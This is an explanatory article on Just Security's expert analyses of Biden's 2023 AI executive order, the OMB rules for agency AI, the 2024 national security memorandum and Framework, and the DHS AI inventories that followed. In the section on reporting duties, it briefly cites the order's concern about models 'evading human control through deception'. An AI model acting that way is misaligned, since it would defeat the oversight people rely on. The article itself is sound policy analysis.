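# Just Security's analysis of the Biden AI executive order and the AI National Security Memorandum

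## What did the Biden administration order on AI, and who analysed it for Just Security?

Just Security is an online journal of national security law and policy at New York University School of Law. Between 2023 and 2025 it published expert comments and essays on the efforts of President Joe Biden's administration to govern artificial intelligence. The administration issued an executive order in October 2023 and rules for federal agencies' own use of AI in March 2024. In October 2024 it issued a national security memorandum covering the military and intelligence uses that the earlier rules had left out. President Donald Trump's administration has since rescinded or replaced all three.

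### The journal and its contributors

Orey (2022), in *Broadening the Conversation*, traces Just Security's launch in September 2013 to concern about American counterterrorism policy after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Much of the journal's early coverage dealt with drone strikes. Ryan Goodman, an NYU law professor and co-founder, wanted a wider range of people in a debate that current and former officials had tended to dominate. The law school's Reiss Center on Law and Security has housed the journal since 2018 and, in *Just Security*, describes it as editorially independent.

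Just Security's readers include congressional staff, diplomats, policymakers and journalists. According to Goodman, members of Congress have drawn on its articles when questioning officials. But Orey is the law school's public affairs director, and most of the people who vouch for the journal in Orey's account edit it or write for it. Their testimony is decent evidence of who reads Just Security, but weaker evidence of its influence.

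The editors ran what amounts to a written symposium on the order and another on the memorandum. They put a few questions to invited experts and printed the answers one after another, each under its writer's name and affiliation. Some answers were two short paragraphs and others were small essays. The contributors did not draft a joint position, and the site's standing notice, which Policy Commons reproduces in *Just Security*, attributes all views to the individual authors.

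Five pieces make up the core of the coverage:

- Just Security's *Experts React* (2023), a symposium on the executive order and the draft rules for agencies, appeared on 6 November 2023 with later additions. It has five contributors.
- Just Security's *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations*, from December 2023, is an essay on the exemptions by two participants in a Senate forum on AI and national security.
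- Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, from 2024, is an essay by Faiza Patel and Patrick Toomey. They looked to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal board that reviews counterterrorism programmes, as a model for overseeing AI.
- Just Security's *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), a symposium with ten contributors, first appeared on 25 October 2024, the day after the memorandum came out.
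- An article of January 2025 examined the Department of Homeland Security's inventory of its own AI uses.

Thirteen people wrote for the two symposia, and two of them, Patel and Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, wrote for both. Three of the ten who wrote in 2024 had worked in the White House. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, had co-written the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 statement of principles that the executive order drew on. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, had been deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council. Brianna Rosen, a senior fellow at Just Security, had also worked at the council.

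Patel and Toomey came from civil liberties organisations. Patel runs the liberty and national security programme at the Brennan Center for Justice, and Toomey is deputy director of the American Civil Liberties Union's National Security Project. Brandon Pugh and Bill Drexel came from Washington think tanks. Pugh was at the R Street Institute, which favours free markets and limited government, and Drexel was at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which works on defence. Thompson Chengeta, a professor of international law in Liverpool, and Keith Dear, a Fujitsu executive and former adviser to the British prime minister, wrote from outside the United States. The other three, who all contributed in 2023, were Bishop Garrison of George Mason University's National Security Institute, Paul Barrett of NYU's Center for Business and Human Rights, and Julie Owono, a digital rights advocate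 who sits on Meta's Oversight Board.

The contributors lean towards law, civil liberties and accountability. In the 2024 symposium, only Pugh warned at any length that restrictions on national security agencies might go too far. Nobody wrote as a serving official of an agency bound by the memorandum; Pugh came closest, as a non-resident fellow at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point. When several contributors agree that a safeguard is too weak, their shared background partly explains the agreement, so the wording of the documents is a better test of whether they are right.

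### The executive order

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) begins with eight principles, on topics including safety, competition, workers' rights and privacy. It then assigns many tasks to federal agencies, most with deadlines counted in days.

Section 4.2 was the part of the order that most directly affected private companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a statute on industrial supply for national defence, to make developers of "dual-use foundation models" report to the government. These were models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts), trained on broad data and applicable across many contexts. They also had to perform well at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, or be easy to modify to do so. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts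 to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

Developers had to disclose their training plans and the security around them, who held the finished model's parameters and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until the Department of Commerce settled on a technical definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second had to report them too. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about eleven and a half days to reach the general threshold for models. Section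 4.2 required disclosure, but companies did not need permission to train or release a model.

The order gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, in consultation with the Department of Energy, AI laboratories, academics and outside evaluators. The department then had to report to the president on which types of model might present those risks and recommend how to regulate or oversee them. The order focused particularly on biological weapons. It told the White House science office to write a screening framework for companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material. Federal research funders were to require their grantees to buy from companies that followed the framework, and Homeland Security was to stress-test the screening. The department also had to set up an advisory board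 on AI safety and security in critical infrastructure.

Most of Just Security's contributors focused on the documents that resulted from two further provisions. Section 10.1 gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies are run, 150 days to issue rules for the government's own use of AI, excluding national security systems. Section 4.8 called for a separate national security memorandum on those systems, with a proposal due to the president within 270 days. The memorandum had to require specific risk-management practices for uses that might affect the rights or safety of people in the United States and, "in appropriate contexts", of foreigners. It also had to address adversaries' use of AI.

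### The OMB guidance

OMB published a draft on 1 November 2023, and the first symposium's contributors were reading that version. Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, issued the final text on 28 March 2024, 150 days after the order. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), also known as M-24-10, applied to nearly the whole executive branch. It covered independent regulators, which the order's definition of an agency had left out, and the Department of Defense's use of AI outside national security systems.

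Each agency first had to name a chief AI officer, within 60 days, to promote AI within the agency and manage its risks. Large agencies also had to convene a governance board, chaired by the deputy secretary, that met at least twice a year.

The officer's next job was to list each of the agency's AI uses at least once a year, send the list to OMB and post a public version. From 2024 the agency also had to mark which uses affected rights or safety and explain how it was handling the risks. The Department of Defense could publish aggregate figures instead of a list, and the intelligence agencies did not have to provide either.

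OMB defined two categories of AI. AI was "rights-impacting" if its output served as a principal basis for a decision about a particular person or entity that had a legal or similarly significant effect on civil rights, equal opportunity or access to critical services. It was "safety-impacting" if its output produced an action, or served as a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. OMB also listed fourteen purposes for each category and presumed that AI used for any of them qualified. The safety list included controlling electrical grids, moving vehicles and carrying out the medical functions of devices. The rights list included facial recognition and social media monitoring by law enforcement, risk assessments in asylum cases, tenant screening, hiring, and the detection of emotions. A chief AI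 officer could rebut the presumption for a particular system, but only with a documented risk assessment and a report to OMB within 30 days.

Agencies had to stop using systems in either category that did not meet minimum risk-management practices by 1 December 2024. For example, a benefits agency might have a model that flags claims as fraudulent, a purpose on the rights list. Before relying on the model, the agency had to write an impact assessment covering the expected benefit, the risks and the quality of the data. It also had to test the model in realistic conditions and have an office that had not helped develop it review the results. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency was not supposed to use the model.

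Once the model was running, staff had to monitor it for declining performance, train its operators, and repeat real-world testing at least once a year. They also had to decide which of the model's actions required additional human oversight. Because the model affected rights, the agency had to check whether performance differed significantly across demographic groups, correct disparities that led to unlawful discrimination, and consult the communities affected. OMB did not expect investigators to consult a fraud suspect, and suggested civil society groups or academics instead.

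A claimant who lost benefits because of the model was entitled to notice of the decision, a way to contact the agency and information on any right to appeal. Where practicable, a person had to be available to reconsider the case. People could also opt out of many rights-impacting systems in favour of a human alternative, but not where the AI was used solely to detect fraud. Individuals could invoke the guidance, although Young qualified most of these duties with phrases such as "consistent with applicable law", and an active law enforcement investigation could justify delaying notice.

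Agencies could avoid the practices mainly through waivers. A chief AI officer could excuse a specific system from one or more practices after finding, in writing, that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground was broader because it depended on the agency's view of its own needs. The officer could not delegate the decision, had to report it to OMB within 30 days and had to recertify it every year. The agency also had to publish a summary of each waiver and its justification, as far as law and government policy allowed. OMB could also give an agency up to one extra year to make a system comply.

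### National security systems and the memorandum

None of this applied to AI in a national security system. The definition, in the US Code at *44 U.S.C. § 3552* (2018), covers any information system that an agency, or a contractor or other organisation on its behalf, uses or operates, provided that the system meets one of these conditions:

- it involves intelligence activities;
- it involves cryptologic activities related to national security;
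- it involves command and control of military forces;
- it involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon;
- it is critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions, unless its use is for routine business such as payroll, finance, logistics or personnel management;
- special procedures protect it at all times because its information is classified in the interest of national defence or foreign policy.

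The exclusion depends on the system, not on the agency that owns it. Routine personnel software at the Pentagon could fall under the OMB guidance, while a Homeland Security tool that involved intelligence activities would not. OMB also exempted intelligence agencies from the minimum practices for systems the exclusion did not cover, though it encouraged them to follow those practices. Patel and others objected that the exclusion was too broad and its limits unclear.

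On 24 October 2024, Biden signed the memorandum meant to fill this gap. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, set three objectives: to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI; to use powerful AI for national security, with appropriate safeguards; and to build a stable and responsible system of international AI governance. Under the first objective, it made the AI Safety Institute, a testing unit within the Department of Commerce, the government's main contact for AI developers. A classified annex covered more sensitive matters, including adversaries' use of AI. A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), set detailed rules for agencies, prohibiting some uses of AI and requiring extra safeguards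 for others it classed as "high-impact". The administration published both documents on the same day as a fact sheet, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), which described the Framework as open to regular updates.

### Timeline

- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **1 November 2023:** OMB publishes its draft guidance for comment.
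- **28 March 2024:** OMB issues the final guidance, M-24-10.
- **24 October 2024:** Biden issues the memorandum, and the White House publishes the Framework.
- **1 December 2024:** The OMB guidance's deadline for the minimum practices arrives.
- **20 January 2025:** Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110.
- **April 2025:** OMB replaces M-24-10 with M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*.
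- **5 June 2026:** Trump signs the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds and replaces the Biden memorandum "and associated guidance".

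## What did contributors say about the executive order and its national security exemption?

The five people who wrote for the November 2023 symposium had only OMB's draft rules to work from. Most of them welcomed the executive order. Their sharpest objections were that a later president could cancel it and that it left out the agencies whose use of AI most worried civil liberties lawyers.

### The November 2023 symposium

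Bishop Garrison told Just Security that the order was the first overarching American framework for AI and a relief to businesses coping with a patchwork of state, local and foreign rules. Garrison thought its main weakness was that it was only an executive order. Presidents have the most authority when they carry out a statute, but Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, and a later president could reverse the order. Paul Barrett agreed, and wanted Congress to revive its efforts on online privacy, transparency at large technology companies and antitrust enforcement. Trump did rescind the order, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

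Barrett also thought the administration had failed to set priorities. The order covered nearly every risk anyone had imagined, and Barrett feared that officials would worry about speculative threats to human survival while neglecting existing harms such as deepfakes, political misinformation and fraud. Barrett did not dismiss the larger dangers, but argued that regulating present systems was the best way to prepare for them.

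Biden directed the Department of Commerce to develop guidance on authenticating and watermarking AI-generated content. Justin Hendrix thought this too optimistic because he believed neither watermarks nor detection tools would ever work reliably at scale. Julie Owono was more hopeful that government pressure would help companies trace where content came from, which they had struggled to do. Neither offered evidence, and they may have had different standards in mind. A watermark that a determined person can remove may still label the output of companies that cooperate. Owono complained that civil society groups and academics, who had helped the administration identify the risks, deserved a larger role in designing the remedies.

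Hendrix called the executive order "primarily a national security order", although it assigned tasks to almost every federal agency. That description fits the reporting duties it placed on companies well, but fits its provisions on workers, competition and privacy less well.

Garrison and Faiza Patel both objected to the exemption for national security systems, an odd gap if national security was so central. Garrison pointed to the Pentagon's race to build swarms of autonomous drones, which surely raised the risks to privacy and civil liberties. Garrison thought the administration should have published its guidance for security agencies with the civilian rules, or even before them, and redacted only the most sensitive parts. It published the memorandum almost seven months after the final civilian rules.

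Patel praised OMB's long list of presumed rights-impacting uses and called the required practices "fairly robust", but described the carve-outs for national security and intelligence as "huge loopholes". Patel accepted that security work might need some different procedures, but argued that the same principles should apply because the public also wants intelligence programmes to be safe, effective and free of discrimination. Patel said Biden could have applied the principles at once and left the details to the later memorandum.

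Patel also could not tell how far the exemption reached. At a briefing before the order's release, an official had said it covered the systems defined in 44 U.S.C. § 3552. Patel noted that other statutes and executive orders could similarly protect other systems.

### The argument against two tiers

Patel developed the criticism with Patrick Toomey in December 2023, just after they had both attended the Senate forum, where most of the technology executives and former officials urged the agencies to adopt AI quickly. In *Statement of Faiza Patel*, Patel (2023) told the senators that the Brennan Center had found little public evidence that many of the agencies' tools worked. In *Statement of Patrick Toomey*, Toomey (2023) asked them to make nondiscrimination, equal protection and due process central to government AI.

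In their Just Security essay, Patel and Toomey objected to a "two-tiered approach". Civilian agencies would have to follow OMB's minimum practices, while agencies running national security systems would follow separate, probably weaker rules, even when their tools affected people in the United States in much the same way. They wanted one baseline for all agencies, with narrow, public modifications where a specific security need justified them.

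Most of their examples came from the Department of Homeland Security. Its Automated Targeting System uses secret algorithms to pick out travellers for closer scrutiny. The department had also signed a $3.4 million contract for algorithms that immigration authorities would use to score social media accounts for "pro-terrorist" sympathies. Its domestic intelligence arm searched Americans' posts for signs of grievance, and each year the department sent police forces thousands of unverified summaries of the results. During the racial justice protests of 2020, it compiled dossiers on protesters and journalists. In 2017, the department's inspector general had criticised five pilot programmes for social media monitoring because they failed to measure whether they worked.

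The FBI used face recognition to identify suspects and had contracted with Clearview AI, a company that scrapes photographs from the internet without consent and claimed to hold 30 billion of them. Patel and Toomey cited six reported cases in which police use of face recognition led to the false arrest of Black people.

This is good evidence that agencies were using unproven tools on Americans, but weaker evidence about the exemption, because the essay does not establish which of these tools counted as national security systems. Face recognition and social media monitoring were both on OMB's final rights list, so an FBI or border system that used them would have fallen under the rules if it was outside the statutory definition of a national security system. OMB left the exclusion in place for systems inside that definition.

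### An overseer for secret systems

Writing again for Just Security in 2024, Patel and Toomey discussed oversight from outside the agencies. They explained that the exemption from OMB's notice requirement mattered because people who learn that an algorithm contributed to a decision can use that information to challenge the decision in court. People who contest national security decisions seldom receive notice, and the government often invokes secrecy to block their cases. An outside body with access to classified material could at least inspect the systems on the public's behalf.

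Patel and Toomey modeled their proposal on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which dates from 2007. The board had published reports on the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' call records and on warrantless surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and they credited it with informing the debates about reform. Congress could expand the board or create a new authority, but either way they wanted the mandate to cover every AI system that OMB had excluded, from the initial decision to deploy it onwards. The mandate would mention civil rights explicitly, because the board's reports had not focused on effects on racial groups and minorities. The authority could recommend that an agency stop using a system if the need for it did not meaningfully outweigh its risks, but Patel and Toomey did not propose a power to order the agency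 to stop.

Much of the proposal aimed to fix the board's design. Only its chair worked full time. The other members received a daily rate for a limited number of days a year, only one had ever served a full six-year term, and the board had often lacked a quorum. Patel and Toomey wanted full-time members with expertise in machine learning as well as civil liberties.

The board could already see classified documents and, through the Attorney General, subpoena outside companies. Congress should add explicit access to training data, testing records and the models themselves. Each agency head would also name an official to notify the authority of existing and planned systems, because overseers cannot investigate systems they do not know about. The authority would also have to seek declassification of its reports. One of the board's members had criticised the board for not seeking declassification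 of a report on XKeyscore, an NSA surveillance programme.

The strongest part of their case was that the board was so small it would have struggled to keep pace with the agencies' adoption of AI. At the end of 2023 it had 25 staff, only one of them identified as a technologist, and its budget that year was $12.3 million. Homeland Security's inspector general had $214.9 million, though for a wider range of work. Since its creation the board had issued eight public reports on counterterrorism programmes, or roughly one every two years, and four follow-up assessments.

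President Trump has also since fired two of the board's members without cause, according to James (2026) in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. The dispute went to court. Meanwhile, the Supreme Court decided the Slaughter case, which concerned a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission, and found that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*.

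In *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*, Birle (2026) reported on 17 November that a federal appeals panel had considered the removal of members of two little-known boards. The privacy board is probably one of them, since James was urging a court to protect it four days earlier. Patel and Toomey had valued the board above all for its independence. If the Slaughter ruling applies to such bodies, the six-year terms Patel and Toomey suggested for a new authority would give its members little protection from removal.

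### Homeland Security's first inventory under the OMB rules

Homeland Security was a good test of the civilian rules because it combines law enforcement, immigration and intelligence units. DHS (2024) traces its annual public list of AI uses, which began in 2022, to a December 2020 executive order from Trump's first term. The 2023 list had 67 entries. The December 2024 list, the first under the new OMB guidance, had 158 active uses, according to Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* (January 2025).

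Part of the increase probably reflects fuller disclosure, since OMB had told agencies to report more of their uses. The lists also wrongly included some entries and omitted others. Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the department did not verify whether its entries were AI, and that one of two cybersecurity entries was not. The department's inspector general found that staff had kept 66 uses on an internal list out of public reporting without formal justification, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

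Just Security's article called the Department of Homeland Security's new AI inventory a significant achievement and focused on how the department had classified its entries. The department listed 39 uses as affecting rights or safety. The classification depended largely on OMB's phrase "a principal basis", and the department seems to have treated many systems as exempt whenever a person reviewed the output.

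One of these systems distinguishes people, animals and vehicles at the border. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) said the system did not affect rights because an agent looks at the result before deciding what to do. Yet the tool is meant to start a process that can end in detention. The department gave a similar answer about a translation tool that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was developing to speak with people who do not speak English, although officers would probably use it to explain rights and deadlines.

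The article argued that a "principal basis" need only be an important factor, and that people tend to defer to automated results even when they are supposed to check them. It also proposed that nearly every use of AI in immigration work should count as rights-impacting, as the department had first presumed. That goes further than the examples require, and a category that includes almost everything doesn't help overseers decide where to look first. But the examples do show that an AI system can still have a great deal of influence over what happens to someone when a human reviews its results.

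Even the 39 acknowledged systems came with thin explanations. CBP published the same paragraph for every rights- or safety-impacting system without an extension, stating that it had identified and mitigated the risks and that the details might be sensitive. One of these systems was CBP One, a public app for asylum applicants. Homeland Security had already described the app's AI in a public privacy assessment, so it is hard to see why all of its risks had to stay secret. The department had also obtained extensions for five systems that could not meet OMB's deadline, but did not explain why it needed to keep using those systems.

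ICE disclosed somewhat more about its Hurricane Score, a rating of how likely a non-citizen in its supervision programme was to abscond. Eric Hysen, the Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer, found that ICE had not tested the algorithm enough for bias. Further tests found no demographic bias, and ICE agreed to keep testing. Garrison had worried in 2023 that chief AI officers would duplicate existing offices, but Hysen's finding is slight evidence that at least one of them did useful work.

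The inventory also partly resolves the question that Patel and Toomey's 2023 essay left open. CBP listed a passenger-vetting system that feeds the Automated Targeting System, and two commercial tools that analyse social media. Homeland Security therefore applied OMB's rules to these tools, even if the exemption might have allowed it not to. But CBP supplied only its standard paragraph on passenger vetting, and because it had extensions for the social media tools, it published nothing about their risks. The inventory omitted the Office of Intelligence and Analysis, the domestic intelligence arm in the essay, because the office's AI fell under the memorandum, whose rules did not require public disclosure.

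### The rescission and M-25-21

Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. Homeland Security still had to publish inventories because Trump's 2020 order and a statute required them. OMB's guidance also stayed in force until April, when M-25-21 replaced it.

Joshua Geltzer, former legal adviser to Biden's National Security Council, found "a lot of continuity" in the new rules when he discussed them with Brianna Rosen in *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape*, a Just Security podcast episode from the same month. Agencies kept their chief AI officers, and Geltzer liked having one senior official to hold responsible, which former colleagues in government used to call "one neck to squeeze". Agencies still had to test sensitive systems before deployment and monitor them afterwards. The two Biden categories, rights-impacting and safety-impacting, became a single one called "high-impact".

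Rosen welcomed a requirement that agencies publish AI strategies within 180 days, in language the public could understand, but Geltzer noticed a stronger push to adopt AI and less attention to equity. According to EconoTimes, OMB's M-25-21 does not repeat the earlier instruction to compare a system's performance across demographic groups, though it keeps impact assessments that cover data on protected groups. OMB still defined the sensitive category by the phrase "principal basis" and still exempted national security systems, both of which contributors had criticised.

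### The inventories since 2025

Homeland Security published its first inventory under M-25-21 in January 2026. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reported that law enforcement was the most common application. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* counted 238 uses. The department classed 55 of them as high-impact and 134 as not. Under OMB's rules, the other 49 were presumed to be high-impact, but the department decided they were not.

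One of the 49 is ELITE, which extracts addresses from records such as warrants and helps ICE decide which neighbourhoods to raid. The department's reason was that officers check the leads, so the tool's output is not a principal basis for any decision. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this defence a fallacy, much as Just Security's article did in January 2025.

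A high-impact label did not guarantee much information either. ICE officers use Mobile Fortify, an app with that label, to identify people from their faces and fingerprints. When asked how it monitors the app for harm to civil liberties, the department answered that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established". EconoTimes found no results or accuracy rate in the entry.

OMB had told agencies to make high-impact systems meet the minimum practices by 3 April 2026 or stop using them. Homeland Security did not post the relevant details until July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The update filled in most of the missing sections and reclassified one airport screening tool as high-impact. ICE also retired the Hurricane Score, which it had used since 2019.

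CBP also downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted its earlier description of the tool's safeguards. ICE moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot", a status that can excuse a system from the minimum practices, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025. ICE's translation service now appeared as a high-impact tool in use since June 2025. This seems to be the same tool that the department had earlier said did not affect rights, which supports Just Security's January 2025 criticism on this point.

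In October 2026 the journal published *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026), which argued that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. GAO had found in February that the inventory contained the required information, but it did so before the April deadline and did not assess whether the systems worked.

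*What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported in the same month that a new provision also lets Homeland Security's chief AI officer waive any requirement in the department's AI directive. Waivers under OMB's 2024 guidance covered only the minimum practices, but the new power extends to uses of AI that the directive prohibits.

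## Did the memorandum and its Framework put real limits on national security agencies?

No official could waive the prohibitions in the Framework, the rules the White House released with the memorandum in October 2024. But most of the prohibitions were narrow, and officials could waive the safeguards that applied to everything else. Breaking Defense (2024) concluded that the two documents aimed to regulate sensitive uses of AI rather than ban them, without slowing the technology race with China.

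### The prohibited uses

The Framework applied to both new and existing AI that an agency used as part of a national security system. Brianna Rosen took the "covered agencies" to be the intelligence community, but the memorandum defined them more broadly, to include any other agency that used AI in such a system. That included the Pentagon, the State Department and the immigration authorities. The definition excluded the Executive Office of the President.

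The White House listed nine prohibited uses:

| Agencies could not use AI to | Qualification |
|---|---|
| Profile, target or track people for exercising their constitutional rights | Only if that was the sole basis |
| Suppress or burden free speech or the right to a lawyer | Only if unlawful |
| Disadvantage people because of race, religion, sex, disability or similar traits | Only if unlawful |
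| Infer a person's emotional state | Allowed for "a lawful and justified reason", such as the health of consenting staff |
| Infer religion, race, sexual orientation, political identity or similar traits from biometric data | Only if the AI relied on nothing else |
| Estimate civilian casualties and other collateral damage before an attack | Allowed with rigorous testing and trained human oversight |
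| Make the final decision on a person's immigration classification or entry | None |
| Issue intelligence reports based solely on AI output | Allowed if readers received a sufficient warning |
| Remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons | None |

Seven of the Framework's nine prohibitions had a qualification. The two that covered only "unlawful" conduct added little to existing law, and the rules on casualty estimates and intelligence reports set conditions on AI use. All nine applied only to AI used "with the intent or purpose" of doing the forbidden thing, so they did not cover a tool that discriminated by accident. The nuclear and immigration rules had no exceptions. The nuclear rule was the firmest, while an agency could comply with the immigration rule by having an official approve the software's recommendation.

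### High-impact uses, waivers and reports

Most of the Framework's requirements concerned "high-impact" AI, whose output was a principal basis for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, human rights, privacy, safety or similar interests. The Framework also presumed that AI was high-impact if it controlled or significantly influenced any of these activities:

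- tracking or identifying people in real time from biometrics alone, for military or law enforcement action;
- classifying someone as a terrorist, insider threat or other security threat, to inform decisions that could affect the person's liberty, job, immigration status or rights;
- determining someone's immigration classification or entry to the United States;
- any purpose on OMB's civilian lists, if it occurred in the United States, affected US persons or had a bearing on immigration;
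- handling sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that might unintentionally become usable as weapons;
- deploying malicious software that let AI rewrite code without human oversight, in ways that risked uncontrolled spread or damage to infrastructure;
- producing and distributing finished intelligence analysis by AI alone.

The list gave foreigners overseas less protection because it covered OMB's purposes only when they had one of those American connections. The Framework also left autonomous weapons to an existing Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09.

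Agencies had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to start applying minimum practices to high-impact AI. These practices largely followed OMB's, including realistic testing, independent evaluation where practicable, checks for bias, and the rule against using AI whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks.

A chief AI officer could waive one or more of the practices for a particular system after consulting the agency's privacy and civil liberties officers or other relevant officials. Each waiver could last up to a year, and the Framework set no limit on renewals. The officer could grant one if following the practice would increase risk, create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The first two grounds were much like the two that OMB allowed.

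The officer had to report each waiver to the head of the department and the president's national security adviser within three days. The adviser also received each agency's annual inventory of high-impact uses. The public was to receive only a yearly total of waivers, any categories that departments added to the lists, and as much of the oversight officials' annual reports as secrecy allowed. OMB had required civilian agencies to publish a summary of each waiver with its justification.

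### An immigration agency monitors social media

Suppose an immigration agency buys software that reads visa holders' posts and scores each person as a possible security threat. The agency first has to decide whether the software is part of a national security system. If it is, the Framework applies; otherwise, the OMB guidance does. In its summary of public comments on the draft guidance, OMB (2024) recorded a worry that agencies would use a trivial security purpose to move immigration tools out from under the OMB guidance. The Framework later reduced the benefit of doing so by adopting OMB's list of sensitive purposes, but the agency would still avoid most of the duties to notify people and publish information.

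The agency then sets the software to track everyone who posts in support of a protest movement. The Framework prohibited this because the tracking is based only on protected speech. So the agency narrows the tracking to supporters who have also visited a certain country. Speech is no longer the sole basis, so the ban no longer applies, even if the visits are innocent and the agency still selects people mainly by their posts. Faiza Patel and Patrick Toomey both made this objection in Just Security. According to Toomey, intelligence programmes at Homeland Security and the FBI had long evaded similar restrictions by citing some additional reason, however vague.

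The software still counts as high-impact for several reasons. It classifies people as security threats in ways that could affect their immigration status, and social media monitoring was on OMB's list. Having an officer review every score should not change that, because the presumption covered AI that "significantly influences" an outcome. However, Homeland Security argued that human review did make a difference for several of its civilian tools.

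Before using the software, the agency therefore has to find out where the vendor's data came from and show that the software suits the task better than the alternatives. It has to test the software on realistic posts and check, for example, whether it misreads Arabic more often than English. It also has to train officers not to defer to the scores.

If the chief AI officer finds that the bias check would hold up a critical screening programme, the officer can waive it. The agency can then run the software for a year without knowing how its errors vary between groups, and can renew the waiver after that. The officer could waive the realistic testing or the independent evaluation on the same grounds. The software still could not make the final immigration decision, and the agency still could not track people solely for their speech. But a visa holder who lost their status would have no right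 under the Framework to learn that software had scored them, and the agency would disclose the waiver to the public only by counting it in an annual total.

### The October 2024 judgements

Suresh Venkatasubramanian summed up the memorandum's restrictions as "kind of, maybe". The Framework seemed more promising to him because it prohibited some uses, including emotion detection, and officials could update it easily. He was unsure whether its many exceptions would turn out to be edge cases or enormous holes. The ease of updating also carried a risk, because a committee of deputies at the National Security Council could loosen the Framework as readily as tighten it.

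Justin Hendrix was more suspicious of the language. He counted 45 uses of "safety" and 16 of "democratic values" in a memorandum meant to spread AI through military, intelligence and police work.

Ashley Deeks described the underlying problem as a "double black box", in which algorithms that are hard to understand are used inside secret operations. Because outsiders cannot inspect either, Deeks wanted agencies to have to justify their use of AI to people at some distance from it. Deeks also objected that the memorandum did not require any reports to Congress, which is true of the memorandum, since its reports went to the president or the national security adviser. But Deeks, Rosen and Brandon Pugh all wrote about the Framework as if it were still to come, although the White House had released it on the same day as the memorandum.

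The Framework did not mention Congress either, but it created an indirect way to inform Congress. It required privacy and civil liberties officers to describe every waiver and its justification in their reports under a 2007 statute, which go to congressional committees and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Toomey was right that neither document named the board, though the board would have received some information through these reports. Patel called the provision potentially important but expected little from it because past reports had often been sanitised. The provision also covered only waivers, so an agency that assessed a system badly without waiving anything would have had nothing to report under it.

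Deeks also suggested that the National Security Council lead an interagency review of high-impact uses, as reportedly happens with targeted killings and offensive cyber operations. The Framework instead left each agency to assess its own uses. An interagency review was perhaps the most practical of the proposals, since it would have brought in critics who already had security clearances. But it would probably have needed a shorter list of uses, because the high-impact category was too broad for a committee to consider every case.

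Rosen objected that agencies which run the waiver process are "grading [their] own homework". The Framework supports this objection. A chief AI officer was supposed to remove barriers to AI within the agency and advocate for AI's benefits. The same officer granted the waivers, chaired the governance board or chose its chair, and could carry out the "independent" evaluation of any system they had not been directly involved in developing.

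Patel doubted that the agencies' other internal watchdogs could make up for this. Homeland Security has a civil rights office and a privacy office, and Patel said they had consistently failed to stop religious profiling, surveillance of Americans for their political beliefs and intelligence reports on journalists. Patel wanted agencies to assign some of the technical staff they were hiring solely to oversight. On a smaller point, Patel mistakenly praised the duty to assess data quality as an addition to OMB's rules, which already contained it.

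Toomey was most troubled that the rules lacked robust oversight and transparency requirements and left agencies to police themselves. Toomey also objected that people harmed by these systems would receive no notice and have no means of redress. The Framework did suggest that oversight officials ensure their agencies had procedures for handling complaints, but people who don't know a system was used on them are unlikely to complain about it. Federal employees and job applicants had more protection, since agencies had to tell them when AI had informed an adverse employment decision and, where practicable, let them appeal to a human. Those decisions included ones about access to classified information, so secrecy alone doesn't explain why the public received no similar right.

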